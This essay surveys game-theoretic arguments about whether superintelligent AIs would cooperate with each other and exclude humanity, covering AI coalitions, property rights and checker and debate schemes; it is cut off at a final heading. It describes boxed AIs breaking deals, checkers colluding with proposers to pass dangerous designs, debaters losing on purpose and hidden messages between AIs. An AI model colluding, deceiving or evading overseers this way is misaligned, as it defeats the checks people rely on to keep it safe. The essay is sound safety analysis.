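AIs that cannot agree on a division might still agree to make their disagreements less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both representatives back their demands with armies, the countries fight a devastating war.

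The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as being as bad as war. The representatives then have the same choices and incentives as before, so they should make the same demands, but there is no war if the demands clash. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, since a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion. A change like this is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves no player worse off, however the players would have played the original game. The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or who would have backed down.

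*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the related idea of a surrogate goal to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. A paperclip maximizer might make itself care as much about some worthless object as about one of its factories. A rival that would have threatened the factory could then threaten the object instead, with the same effect, and carrying out the threat would destroy nothing of value. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

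The improvement can also come from payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken in which the second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so that player would not normally do it. The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" in secret and bind themselves to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote. The table shows each pair of payoffs before and after the agreement.

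| | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes, and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 units. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' reasons for daring or swerving are the same as before. Even two players who each expected the other to swerve can accept the agreement.

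Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write down. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in essentially every game that is not constant-sum. Two of the 20 superintelligences in item 34 could perhaps sell such a contract to one of the other 18. AIs that cannot read each other's networks might also be able to use the improvements studied in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which are based on promises that the players can check by watching what happens.

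None of this makes the disagreement go away. Two players who both write "dare" still get −2 each, when they could have had 4 each. They also have to agree on which improvement to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by having programs renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen by default, and if the result is wasteful, both switch to a better outcome that both have proposed. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, including that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate, this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for another.)

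In the scheduling example, the guarantee is worth 1 to each person, as in slot 3, while tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would have averaged 2. When two AIs are dividing 10 units, the guarantee is worth nothing to either, because giving all 10 to the other side is efficient. The guarantee protects AIs from wars that are worse than surrender, but it doesn't ensure that they will reach a bargain. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players may do no better than the guaranteed minimum.

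### Merging into one agent

The most literal reading of "behave as a single agent" is that the AIs merge. They could agree to maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions, *w* × (paperclips) + (1 − *w*) × (staples), where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose they control two mines. The first has enough ore for 8 paperclips or 4 staples, and the second has enough for 4 paperclips or 8 staples. If the AIs divide each mine equally, they make 6 paperclips and 6 staples. With *w* at one half, the merged agent uses the first mine for paperclips and the second for staples, and makes 8 of each.

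The merged agent makes the same choice for any *w* between 1/3 and 2/3, so the AIs don't have to agree on an exact weight. But if *w* is above 2/3, both mines make paperclips and the staples maximizer gets nothing. If the mines were equally good for both products, this would happen for any *w* above one half. Merging therefore still leaves the AIs to bargain over the weight, and they could commit to incompatible weights just as they could to incompatible shares.

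Merging is harder still if the AIs disagree about facts. Critch proved in 2017 that when agents with different beliefs reach an efficient agreement, the weights generally can't stay fixed. Each agent's weight grows or shrinks according to how much probability it had given to what happened. Suppose two AIs start with equal weights, and the first gives an event an 80% chance while the second gives it 20%. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2 if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't.

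The agreement works like a bet. If each AI values every unit of resources equally, the one with the larger weight gets all 10 units. Each AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 8 units, compared with 5 from an even split. Both accept, although their expectations add up to 16 units and only 10 exist. But the merged system has two sets of beliefs, and its goals depend on whose predictions come true. When an ordinary agent's prediction fails, it changes its beliefs but doesn't care any less about paperclips. So the merged AIs can act through one program without being a single agent in the textbook sense.

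They also have to keep the agreement when their relative strengths change. The commenter who called the game zero-sum expected any alliance to end once one AI could overpower the other at little loss to itself. This is a serious objection if the AIs remain separate and can't bind themselves permanently. They could avoid the problem by building a joint successor with the agreed goals and handing over their resources to it in small portions. If each portion is 1% of what an AI owns, an AI that stops contributing after the other's turn gains only about that much. Once they have handed everything over, neither AI has the power to break the deal.

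One ending of AI 2027, a 2025 fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, contains such a deal. An American AI and a Chinese AI persuade their governments to replace both of them with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, which officially serves humanity but actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. New chips that reveal tampering replace the old ones gradually, so that neither side gains a temporary advantage. The story shows how a joint successor might work, but it isn't evidence that two real AIs would agree on its goals.

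With more than two AIs, they must also settle who gets to join. Suppose any two of three AIs can together seize 10 units and shut out the third. If all three agree to an equal split, two of them can leave and take 5 each. The third can then offer one of them 6 and keep 4, and the AI left out can respond by offering the third more than 4. Whatever the division, some pair can gain by making a new deal. Binding agreements would stop this, but they would give each AI a reason to rush into a pair before the other two do, which is another commitment race. Twenty superintelligences could form more than a million groups, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain why the group that forms would include all of them.

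## Why humans are said to be left out of the bargain

Yudkowsky expects humanity to be outside the group, whichever superintelligences end up in it. Item 34 gives the reason only briefly, saying that humans can't reason reliably about the AIs' code. He explained more fully in the comments on Drexler's 2022 post, after a commenter objected that AIs with unrelated goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with people.

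Yudkowsky replied that the AIs' cooperation doesn't depend on having similar goals. He said each AI can work out the range of ways another might be thinking and make its own choice depend on the result. People can't do this with a superintelligence, he argued, and he called the ability "a requirement on being able to join" a coalition based on logical decision theory. He added that people who could meet the requirement wouldn't need several AIs, because they could bargain with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

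### What it takes to join

An AI gains by keeping a bargain only if its partner's help depends on whether the AI will keep it. If the partner would help anyway, keeping the bargain leaves the AI worse off. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, for the same reason.

Nate Soares developed this argument in a 2022 essay written with Yudkowsky's help. He wanted to correct the belief that agents following logical decision theory are friendly to one another, and that a paperclip maximizer might therefore leave humanity a few galaxies. He wrote that an agent following this theory would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock does the same thing whether the agent cooperates or defects.

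Soares then imagines a paperclip maximizer locked in a box. He thinks a real one would manipulate its way out, but for the sake of argument he gives the key to a person it can't manipulate. The person offers to open the box in return for half the universe. After studying the AI's code, the person thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep the deal. That is worth a quarter of the universe on average, so the person opens the box. Much later, the AI considers whether the person would have kept the box shut if the AI were going to break the deal. The person was guessing and would have opened the box either way, so the AI keeps everything.

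How well the person must judge the AI depends on the share of the universe they ask for in return for releasing it. Suppose the person always releases an AI that will keep the bargain, and has probability *c* of catching one that would cheat. If the person asks for a fraction *f* of the universe, an AI that keeps the bargain gets 1 − *f*, while one that plans to cheat gets 1 − *c* on average. Keeping the bargain is better for the AI only if *c* is greater than *f*. To get half the universe, the person has to catch more than half of the cheats, but to get 1% of it, catching one in 50 would be enough.

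Soares expects the AI to refuse even a modest deal for a single star system, which he puts at about 10^−24 of the resources within reach, because the relevant *c* is the chance that this person would have caught this AI, not a success rate across many AIs. A person who looked in the wrong place leaves evidence of having done so. Soares thinks a superintelligence could study that evidence until it was surer of the mistake than anyone could be that a fair coin won't land heads 80 times in a row.

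The AI has a reason to make itself easy to understand, since people might then release it, but it has a stronger reason to look trustworthy while planning to cheat. Soares suggests that it could hide a password in a part of its mind that people don't understand, and keep its bargains only with those who can find the password. That would include another superintelligence but not people.

Soares concludes that anyone able to verify such a bargain could probably build an AI that helped people without one. A commenter on the essay replied that checking code might be easier than writing it. That is often true, and Soares admitted he wasn't sure that the two abilities go together. But here, whoever wrote the code would be trying to deceive the checker, which removes much of the usual advantage of checking over writing.

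Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted several of these points but thought the claim Soares argued against was too ambitious. Greenblatt considered it fairly likely that misaligned AIs would spend between a trillionth and a millionth of their resources on what living people want. On Soares's figures, a trillionth is about a trillion star systems. Greenblatt warned that AIs might still kill very many people in a conflict or in a rush to expand. Soares acknowledged that distant aliens might trade with an AI to have some record of humanity preserved, but he called this relying on the aliens' compassion. Neither possibility requires people to join the AIs' coalition, since both depend on others caring about people or making a trade.

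### Skill and leverage

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument of item 34 with more examples in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are honest, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trust. People couldn't take part because they couldn't propose a trustworthy design or tell a fair proposal from a swindle.

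Yudkowsky and Soares add a separate argument about power. They describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions by running across a board. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power, whatever the law said. Even a mouse that could read people's minds perfectly, and so knew that the residents planned to take over, would have no way to stop them.

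Better tools for understanding AIs would help with the problem raised by the first argument, but they would help with the second only if people also had something to offer or withhold.

### Two AIs and humanity

A game with three players shows how much a bargain depends on power. Two AIs and humanity have 10 units to divide, and any group of players can leave the negotiations and take whatever it can win on its own. A division is stable if no group could do better by leaving.

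Suppose the AIs can take all 10 units if they work together, while humanity adds nothing to either side. If a proposed division gives humanity 1 unit, the AIs get only 9, so they reject it and take all 10. Every stable division therefore gives humanity nothing, even if people could read the AIs' code perfectly.

The result changes with what humanity can do:

| What groups can win | Stable divisions | Humanity's share |
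|---|---|---|
| The two AIs can win 10; one AI with humanity can win 0 | Any split of the 10 units between the AIs | 0 |
| The two AIs can win 10; one AI with humanity can win 4 | Any split between the AIs that gives each at least 4 | 0 |
| The two AIs can win 9 because a fight with humanity destroys 1 unit; one AI with humanity can win 0 | Any division that gives the AIs at least 9 between them | Between 0 and 1 |
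| Any two players can win 10 | None | Depends on who makes a deal |

In the second case, humanity is useful as an ally but still gets nothing. Each AI can threaten to side with humanity, which protects that AI from a bad deal with the other. In the third case, humanity can get up to 1 unit, the amount the AIs save by not fighting it.

If any two players can win by joining forces, humanity can always offer one AI a better deal than the other AI does, just as the excluded AI could in the earlier example with three AIs. Yudkowsky's "natural and obvious equilibrium" is then no longer obvious, because an AI can do better by siding with people.

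Yudkowsky's requirement matters most in this case. Once the AI has won with humanity's help, it can keep all 10 units unless something holds it to the agreement. People who foresee this have no reason to help. If the AIs can bind themselves to each other but not to people, the only dependable alliance is between the AIs, and humanity again gets nothing. People therefore need both enough power to be worth including and a way to make the agreement binding.

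*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines that power in a model of bargaining between one AI and humanity. Suppose the AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people can gain from leaving them more than that only if losing their labour and institutions would reduce its output by more than a tenth. If it needs nothing from people, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce.

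Even then, people may not get that much. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people this could be less than they had before AI. Mohseni assumes without proof that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), suggesting that the more valuable AIs' property is, the more damage people can do by breaking it. He also noted the likely reply that AIs may get much better at security.

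### Whether the line runs between AIs and people

The economist Robin Hanson can believe that AIs will become powerful, but he doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against people. When Daniel Kokotajlo compared humanity's position to that of horses, Hanson answered that horses never built humans or brought them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse. People are building AIs, and each AI begins with an owner, a job and rivals.

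Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece. Starting in 1500, it hires many Europeans, but its laws forbid Atlanteans to learn European languages or ideas. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo found it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge merely because the Europeans had started as their employees. He granted that people might train AIs to be bad at coordinating, but didn't expect this to happen by default.

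The story is a good answer to the idea that AIs will stay in their place because they start out as servants. It is a weaker answer to Hanson's doubt about a coalition, since the Europeans could take over Atlantis while fighting among themselves. But perhaps item 34 doesn't need a lasting coalition of all the AIs. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that European powers often fought each other alongside native allies and then left those allies out of the settlement. In the three-player game, humanity likewise has bargaining power only as long as an AI needs help to win.

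A company will probably inspect its own AIs with every tool it has. One LessWrong commenter argued that it is unclear why AIs with different owners would be as open to each other. People might therefore understand an AI better than its potential partners do, which would reverse the asymmetry in item 34. This would last only until the AIs found ways to show each other their code or to recognise each other's reasoning from outside.

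An AI also has reason to be wary of other AIs. A partner strong enough to help it against humanity would also be strong enough to threaten it afterwards, so humanity may be the safer ally. European rulers chose weaker allies for this reason, though those allies did not always benefit much.

### AIs that partly care about people

People wouldn't have to understand the superintelligences if one of them wanted what people want. That AI could read the others' code, make commitments they could check, and bargain for humanity's share.

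The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this idea to argue that a world with many superintelligences is probably safer than a world with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI dominates, humanity has only that 10% chance, but in a large population about a tenth of the AIs will be on humanity's side. They add that small countries often gain influence by joining coalitions. They acknowledge that people could die as bystanders if the AIs fought long wars.

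If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is an 88% probability that at least one is, and on average two are. Two aligned AIs of ordinary strength would have as good a claim to a place in the coalition as any other two, and a tenth of the universe would be far better for humans than nothing. But if the same training methods cause the same failures in every AI, the chances aren't independent. At the extreme, either all 20 are aligned or none is, and the probability that at least one is aligned falls to 10%.

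The AIs might not need to be fully aligned. In the thread under Drexler's post, the commenter who thought AIs were in a zero-sum contest imagined two AIs that both want to preserve people, but one wants to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wants to increase it. The natural compromise is to preserve people and leave that capacity unchanged. If AIs make different mistakes, bargaining could cancel out some of them.

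One reply in the thread was that the 20 AIs might still kill everyone and divide the universe, which would then merely contain a few more things that people like. The compromise in the example also works only because both AIs already want people to survive, which is the hardest part to arrange. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), which responds in part to items 34 and 35, considers building many AIs with slightly mistaken versions of human values and letting them reach a consensus. It calls the assumption that their mistakes would be mostly unrelated "wildly optimistic".

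Mohseni's model also suggests that a little care for people may not be enough. If an AI always wants more resources, and its use for them grows with its abilities, the alignment needed to keep people as well off as before approaches perfection. An AI that was satisfied with less could leave people plenty while giving up little. Greenblatt's estimate likewise concerns only a tiny share of resources, but an AI could give people that much and still leave them worse off than before it existed.

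### Law, trade and reputation

People cooperate with companies and governments whose inner workings they don't understand. They rely on contracts, courts and past behaviour. AIs might rely on these too, and people could then be part of the arrangement without reading any code.

In his 2022 response to the list, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was convinced that the AIs' need for a rule of law would not save people. But he thought item 34 wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already agree with it, and that Yudkowsky should have made the point at greater length.

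One reader then asked what would happen if AIs developed slowly, under human laws and customs, and settled into forms of cooperation that people could still join. Another commenter replied that AIs could obey human law while they were weak and replace it once they were strong. For example, an AI might bind itself never to use a new weapon against anyone who can inspect its code and has made the same promise. Only other AIs could qualify for this protection. If the AIs found a legal system useful, they could negotiate a new one after the humans were dead.

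The fullest answer to this is in *The case for AI property rights* by Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, worth about $1 trillion, when they could change the law and would win a war. Assadi's main explanation is that after a seizure every owner would fear being next, and investment would collapse. AIs that owned property within the human legal system would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if people did no useful work.

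In the podcast, Filan objected that AIs could distinguish those who produce something from those who don't. A useful AI would then have nothing to fear if useless humans were robbed. Assadi answered that AIs become obsolete too. An older AI that had accumulated savings would one day be in humanity's position, so it wouldn't want a rule that the strong may rob the useless.

How much AIs would gain by taking human wealth depends on how much people own. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs took everything and shared it in proportion to their holdings, each would become about 1% richer. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth should refuse if the theft raised its chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. If people owned half of all wealth, the theft would double each AI's holdings and be worth a risk of up to 50%. So Assadi's argument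 is much stronger when the human share is small than when it is large.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the added risk would be close to zero. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from neighbours, and AIs could similarly respect each other's property but not people's. They could also inspect each other's minds rather than guess. Assadi doubts this, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. As long as AIs have to predict each other from past behaviour, robbing people would suggest that an AI might also mistreat its partners.

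This uncertainty also arises in Christiano's objection about messy AIs. If AIs can judge each other only by behaviour, how they treat people is evidence of how they would treat each other, and law may protect people for a while. If they can inspect each other's reasoning well, that evidence loses its value. Even in the first case, an AI that can defend itself may not be worried by a partner that robs people, because it might learn only that the partner robs those who can't fight back.

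Assadi's examples are mixed. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stock. Europeans in Tasmania, by contrast, shared no law with the society there, saw no authority in it to negotiate with, and destroyed it. Assadi concludes that expropriation is more likely if a powerful society of AIs meets humanity suddenly, and less likely if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually. Filan accepted that most differences in sophistication don't prevent cooperation, but thought there might still be a few great leaps, as language was for humans, that would exclude people from it.

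He suggested that one such leap might be the ability to accurately simulate a partner before making a deal. Assadi thought people could take part if AIs simulated human brains or trained models on human data. But this would let AIs predict people, whereas Yudkowsky says people must be able to predict AIs to take part.

### Deals between people and AIs

Some recent proposals try to give AIs a reason to bargain before they are strong enough to do without people. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts and own property, so that both sides can profit from repeated trade. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Assadi's January 2026 version doesn't assume that AIs will want human labour. It also gives AIs a right to wages, so a company could recover its training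 costs only by building AIs that wanted to repay it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* points out that an unaligned AI might ask for such rights instead of trying to escape.

Any such deal needs promises that the other side can believe, and people and AIs have different difficulties with this.

An AI can read a law or a contract, and can check whether people have honoured earlier ones. People can also make their promises more credible by arranging to be penalised if they break them. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives the example of the Amish, who can negotiate lower medical fees because their communities reliably expel anyone who sues. But a government can repeal an AI's rights, and the AI may have no court to appeal to and no way to punish the government.

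An AI's promise is harder to check by reading its network, but people can sometimes constrain what the AI does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses software that enforces agreements automatically, and changes to an agent's weights that make it take a promised action. It also notes that the user can get around the second method by shutting the agent down, and so can break a promise that the AI itself may be unable to break.

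Whether people have to trust an AI depends largely on who acts first. In Soares's example, the person opens the box before being paid, so they have to rely on a promise they can't check. If an AI instead finds a flaw in a security system in return for control of a small fund, people may be able to test the result before they release the money. They then don't have to know whether the AI is honest, but the AI has to trust them to pay. A neutral party could hold the fund and release it when the test succeeds. This wouldn't work for a task whose result people can't evaluate, such as the design of a safe superintelligence.

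Commitment devices also wouldn't make people's temporary advantage permanent. Mohseni applies a result from the study of war, which is that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. An AI might honour many small deals while it still needs people, then break the next one when it no longer does. Commitment devices are therefore most useful while people still have leverage, and an agreement meant to last longer has to bind the AI before that leverage is gone.

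*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". If people develop a reliable way for an AI to prove that it will keep its word, the AI could use the same method to make a deal with another AI.

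## Schemes that set AIs to check one another

People who can't read a superintelligence's code might still ask a second AI to check its work. In item 35, Yudkowsky gives the example of a proposer that designs a nanotechnological system and a checker that reviews the design. The proposer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Since neither cares about the other's goal, people hope the checker will report a dangerous design.

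### The checker's choice

In Yudkowsky's main version, the proposer commits to sharing half the universe with any AI that checks the design and lets it through. The proposer doesn't have to know what the checker wants or exchange messages with it. The checker studies the design, sees that it would give the proposer control of the world, and works out what kind of AI wrote it. If it concludes that such an AI would keep the commitment, it tells people that the design is safe.

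In the simpler version, the offer is code, hidden in the design, for a new AI that will divide the universe between the checker and the AI that wrote the design. The checker has to read the design to do its job, so it must also read the offer. Even if people cut every other connection between the two AIs, this one would remain.

If the checker values resources in proportion to their quantity, with the whole universe worth 1 and nothing worth 0, then passing the design is worth ½ × *s* × *k*. Here *s* is the chance that the plan succeeds once the checker has passed the design, and *k* is the chance that the checker then gets its half. The checker colludes if this value is more than *r*, the value it expects from staying loyal and reporting the design.

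| Plan succeeds (*s*) | Promise kept (*k*) | Value of passing | Choice if *r* = 0.01 | Choice if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Pass | Report |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | Report | Report |

Loyalty might be worth 0.01 to the checker because people have credibly promised it 1% of the universe, or 0.1 because it thinks it has a 10% chance of seizing everything for itself later. In the second case, it may honestly report a rival's plot to preserve its own chance of taking over.

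The proposer doesn't have to offer half, because any share above *r* ÷ (*s* × *k*) is enough. That is 4% if *r* is 0.01 and *s* and *k* are both 0.5. With so many acceptable splits, the two AIs are less likely to fail to agree on one than two equal rivals would be.

A checker with modest wants is much harder to bribe. Suppose people can give it 90% of everything it could ever use, and half the universe would give it 100%. It should then pass the design only if *s* × *k* is above 0.9. Yudkowsky's example works partly because a paperclip maximizer always wants more paperclips.

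In the simpler version, *k* measures how likely the checker is to have read the hidden code correctly, instead of the proposer's honesty. The proposer might write a successor that appears to share the universe but keeps all of it for staples, and the checker would have to notice. People would choose a checker for its skill at finding hidden dangers, and the same skill would help it accept this bribe safely.

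### What the bargain requires

For the two AIs to make a deal, the checker has to care about the distant future. Yudkowsky's example starts with two AIs that already have goals for the whole universe. An AI that wants only to give a correct verdict on the design in front of it would gain nothing from an offer of half the universe. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that an AI can have broad knowledge without broad ambitions. For example, a machine translation system learns from text about almost everything, and would have to understand still more to translate better, yet all it does is turn one piece of text into another. He thinks many other tasks could follow this pattern, though he leaves open how many.

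The checker also has to know that people will build the design if it approves, and that they aren't just testing the checker. If nine out of ten such designs are tests, the chance of success falls to a tenth. In the second row of the table, this lowers the value of passing from 0.125 to 0.0125, before counting what the checker loses when people catch it.

Finally, the checker needs good evidence that it will get its share. If the AIs are large neural networks that can't predict each other from their code, *k* may be small in both versions.

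*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists possible consequences for the team's work, including confining AIs to limited domains and limiting what AIs know about their own situation. Together these would make the first two requirements harder to meet, though neither was specifically a defence against collusion. But a checker that knows little about the world may miss what a dangerous design would do in it.

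### Selecting for competition

The argument so far has been about what the checker would gain. In disagreement 24 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that this is mostly the wrong question. He writes that realistic proposals don't have to rely on the AIs' incentives and can instead rely on gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to improve its score.

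Suppose people score a checker by how many genuine flaws it finds in other AIs' proposals. Letting flaws through lowers the score, so training works against any tendency to do so, whether it comes from incompetence or from a secret agreement. People keep searching until they have an AI that raises convincing objections. They don't have to offer it anything for its loyalty, because they select it by its behavior.

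Christiano thinks Yudkowsky switches between two claims: that the AIs will cooperate with each other, and that the activities people can verify, and so train for, won't work as checks. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if both are true. If each claim independently had a 70% chance of being true, the conclusion would have only a 49% chance. Christiano adds that he may have misunderstood item 35, which might be a response to "random things people say on the internet" and not to the strategies researchers are exploring.

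He is right that item 35 defends the first claim and barely addresses the second. But elsewhere in the same post he agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. This weakens his reply, because a secretly disloyal checker would then report every flaw it found in training and score as highly as a loyal one, so gradient descent would make it excellent at checking without making it loyal.

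That matters because collusion has to succeed only once. A checker might give honest verdicts on a million designs and a false one on the next, and people might not survive to train the tendency out. Christiano would probably answer by drawing on two of his other disagreements. He expects developers to keep training AIs as their abilities gradually increase, so the move from safe practice to dangerous use need not be sudden. He also thinks researchers can study AIs that pretend to be aligned before such AIs become dangerous. These are reasons to expect warnings, but they don't show how people would distinguish the two checkers if both behaved perfectly up to the decisive case.

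The second claim depends on whether people can recognise a good objection. Christiano writes that in almost every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than producing one. One DeepMind respondent gave the same reason for rejecting item 30, which says that people cannot check any output powerful enough to save the world. Checking has less of an advantage when the author is trying to deceive, and a nanotechnological design might take people years to understand. People may therefore need help from other AIs even to judge the checker's objections.

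### Debate

Debate is the best-known way to provide that help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs take turns arguing opposite sides, and a human judge rewards the one that was more truthful and useful. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest argument would be the best way to win.

Debate is attractive because a judge can settle a dispute without checking the whole answer. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a million numbers. Each gives a subtotal for each half. Since their totals differ, their subtotals must differ for at least one half, and the debate continues with that half. A debater that lied about the total has to lie about a smaller sum at each stage. After 20 divisions only one number remains, and the judge can look it up to see which debater lied.

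Irving, Christiano and Amodei formalized this idea with a judge whose working time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the question, such as its square or cube. A single AI can convince such a judge of the answers to problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins certain board games with perfect play.

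They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with the debate and 60% without it. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

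One obstacle in the theory is that a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many plausible pieces without either side knowing which piece is wrong, so the honest debater may be unable to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a version of debate in which one debater divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in these estimates.

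All of these results assume that each debater is trying to win. Item 35 is an argument against that assumption. A debate is a constant-sum game only if the debaters care about nothing outside it. Two such AIs have nothing to offer each other, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But suppose that winning is worth 1 to each debater and losing 0, while persuading the judge to build a disguised successor is worth 500 to both. Either AI would then willingly lose a debate to bring that about.

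Christiano's argument about selection also applies to debate. An AI that regularly let its opponent win would score badly, and training would change it. The DeepMind respondent who would reject item 35 if it covered debate cited Christiano's disagreement 24 as the reason. But an AI that cares about outcomes beyond the debate could argue honestly until it reached a question where losing on purpose would serve its goals.

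Even without collusion, debate works only if the AIs can't talk the judge into the wrong answer. Christiano writes in disagreement 25 that Yudkowsky seems to expect AIs capable of a decisive task to be so good at manipulating people that debates between them would be pointless. Christiano replies that AIs might become superhuman at either research or persuasion first. He thinks research is more likely to come first, because developers will mainly train AIs to do it, give them tools for it and have many of them work on it together, while a debater often has to manipulate the judge alone. He also very weakly expects AIs to have more of a natural advantage in research than in persuasion, because evolution did little to prepare people for research.

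In a footnote, Christiano's post lists difficulties with such methods that he thinks are as serious as those in the 2022 list. He writes that it is very hard even to set up a game in which no strategy does better than honesty. He adds that most known training methods seem limited to questions that people could answer themselves with far more time to think. A design for nanotechnology might be within that limit, but some of a superintelligence's other ideas might not.

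### Drexler's case for many unlike systems

Some versions of debate have an AI argue against a copy of itself. This is close to the worst possible arrangement for preventing collusion, because two copies could cooperate just by recognising each other, without anyone else having to agree. Drexler proposes roughly the opposite, which is to get trustworthy answers from individually untrustworthy AIs by making them too different to conspire. He says that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

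Drexler has in mind "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. His 2019 report gives five pairs of conditions, each contrasting one that helps oracles collude with one that hinders them. He suggests ordinary design choices that would produce the hindering conditions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), his updated version of the argument, also covers communication.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | A design that provides this |
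|---|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs | Several AIs propose competing answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | The conspiracy fails unless every AI joins | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| AIs with similar histories and aims | AIs with different histories and opposed aims | Proposers and critics have different objectives |
| Free communication | Few channels between AIs | Each AI is connected only to those it needs |
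| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly out of sight | Fixed AIs that keep no memory from one problem to the next |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge | Each AI gets only the information its task requires |

He argues that people would want most of these features anyway. Companies already use independent auditors, and an engineer who wants a reliable answer has reason to ask several different systems. Preventing collusion might therefore take little extra effort.

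Drexler anticipated the argument from decision theory three years before Yudkowsky published item 35. In a footnote, he describes a worst case in which almost isolated superintelligences infer that others like them exist, and collude because of the decision theory they follow. He replies that AIs with such powers of inference would also infer that superintelligences *unlike* them exist, including adversarial judges and competitors, and would then recognise that deception is risky or hopeless.

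This reply works if the judges are adversaries. If they are secretly willing to collude, an AI with the same powers of inference would work that out too. Drexler has shown that great intelligence could lead AIs to expect betrayal, but whether it does depends on what kinds of AI have been built, and he hasn't shown that people can build the right kinds.

Drexler's conditions also differ in how well they would prevent the plot in item 35. Removing memory stops AIs from rewarding each other over time, but Yudkowsky's proposer and checker need only a single deal. Limiting communication stops them from negotiating, but the checker can find the offer in the design itself or infer it from what kind of AI wrote the design. Withholding information is more promising, since it lowers the checker's confidence in both *s* and *k*. However, AIs might hide messages in innocent-looking answers. In his 2022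 exchange with readers, Drexler suggested controlling what background knowledge a sender and receiver share, which could make their messages easier for people to interpret. He left open how to train AIs not to use hidden codes.

### How much numbers help

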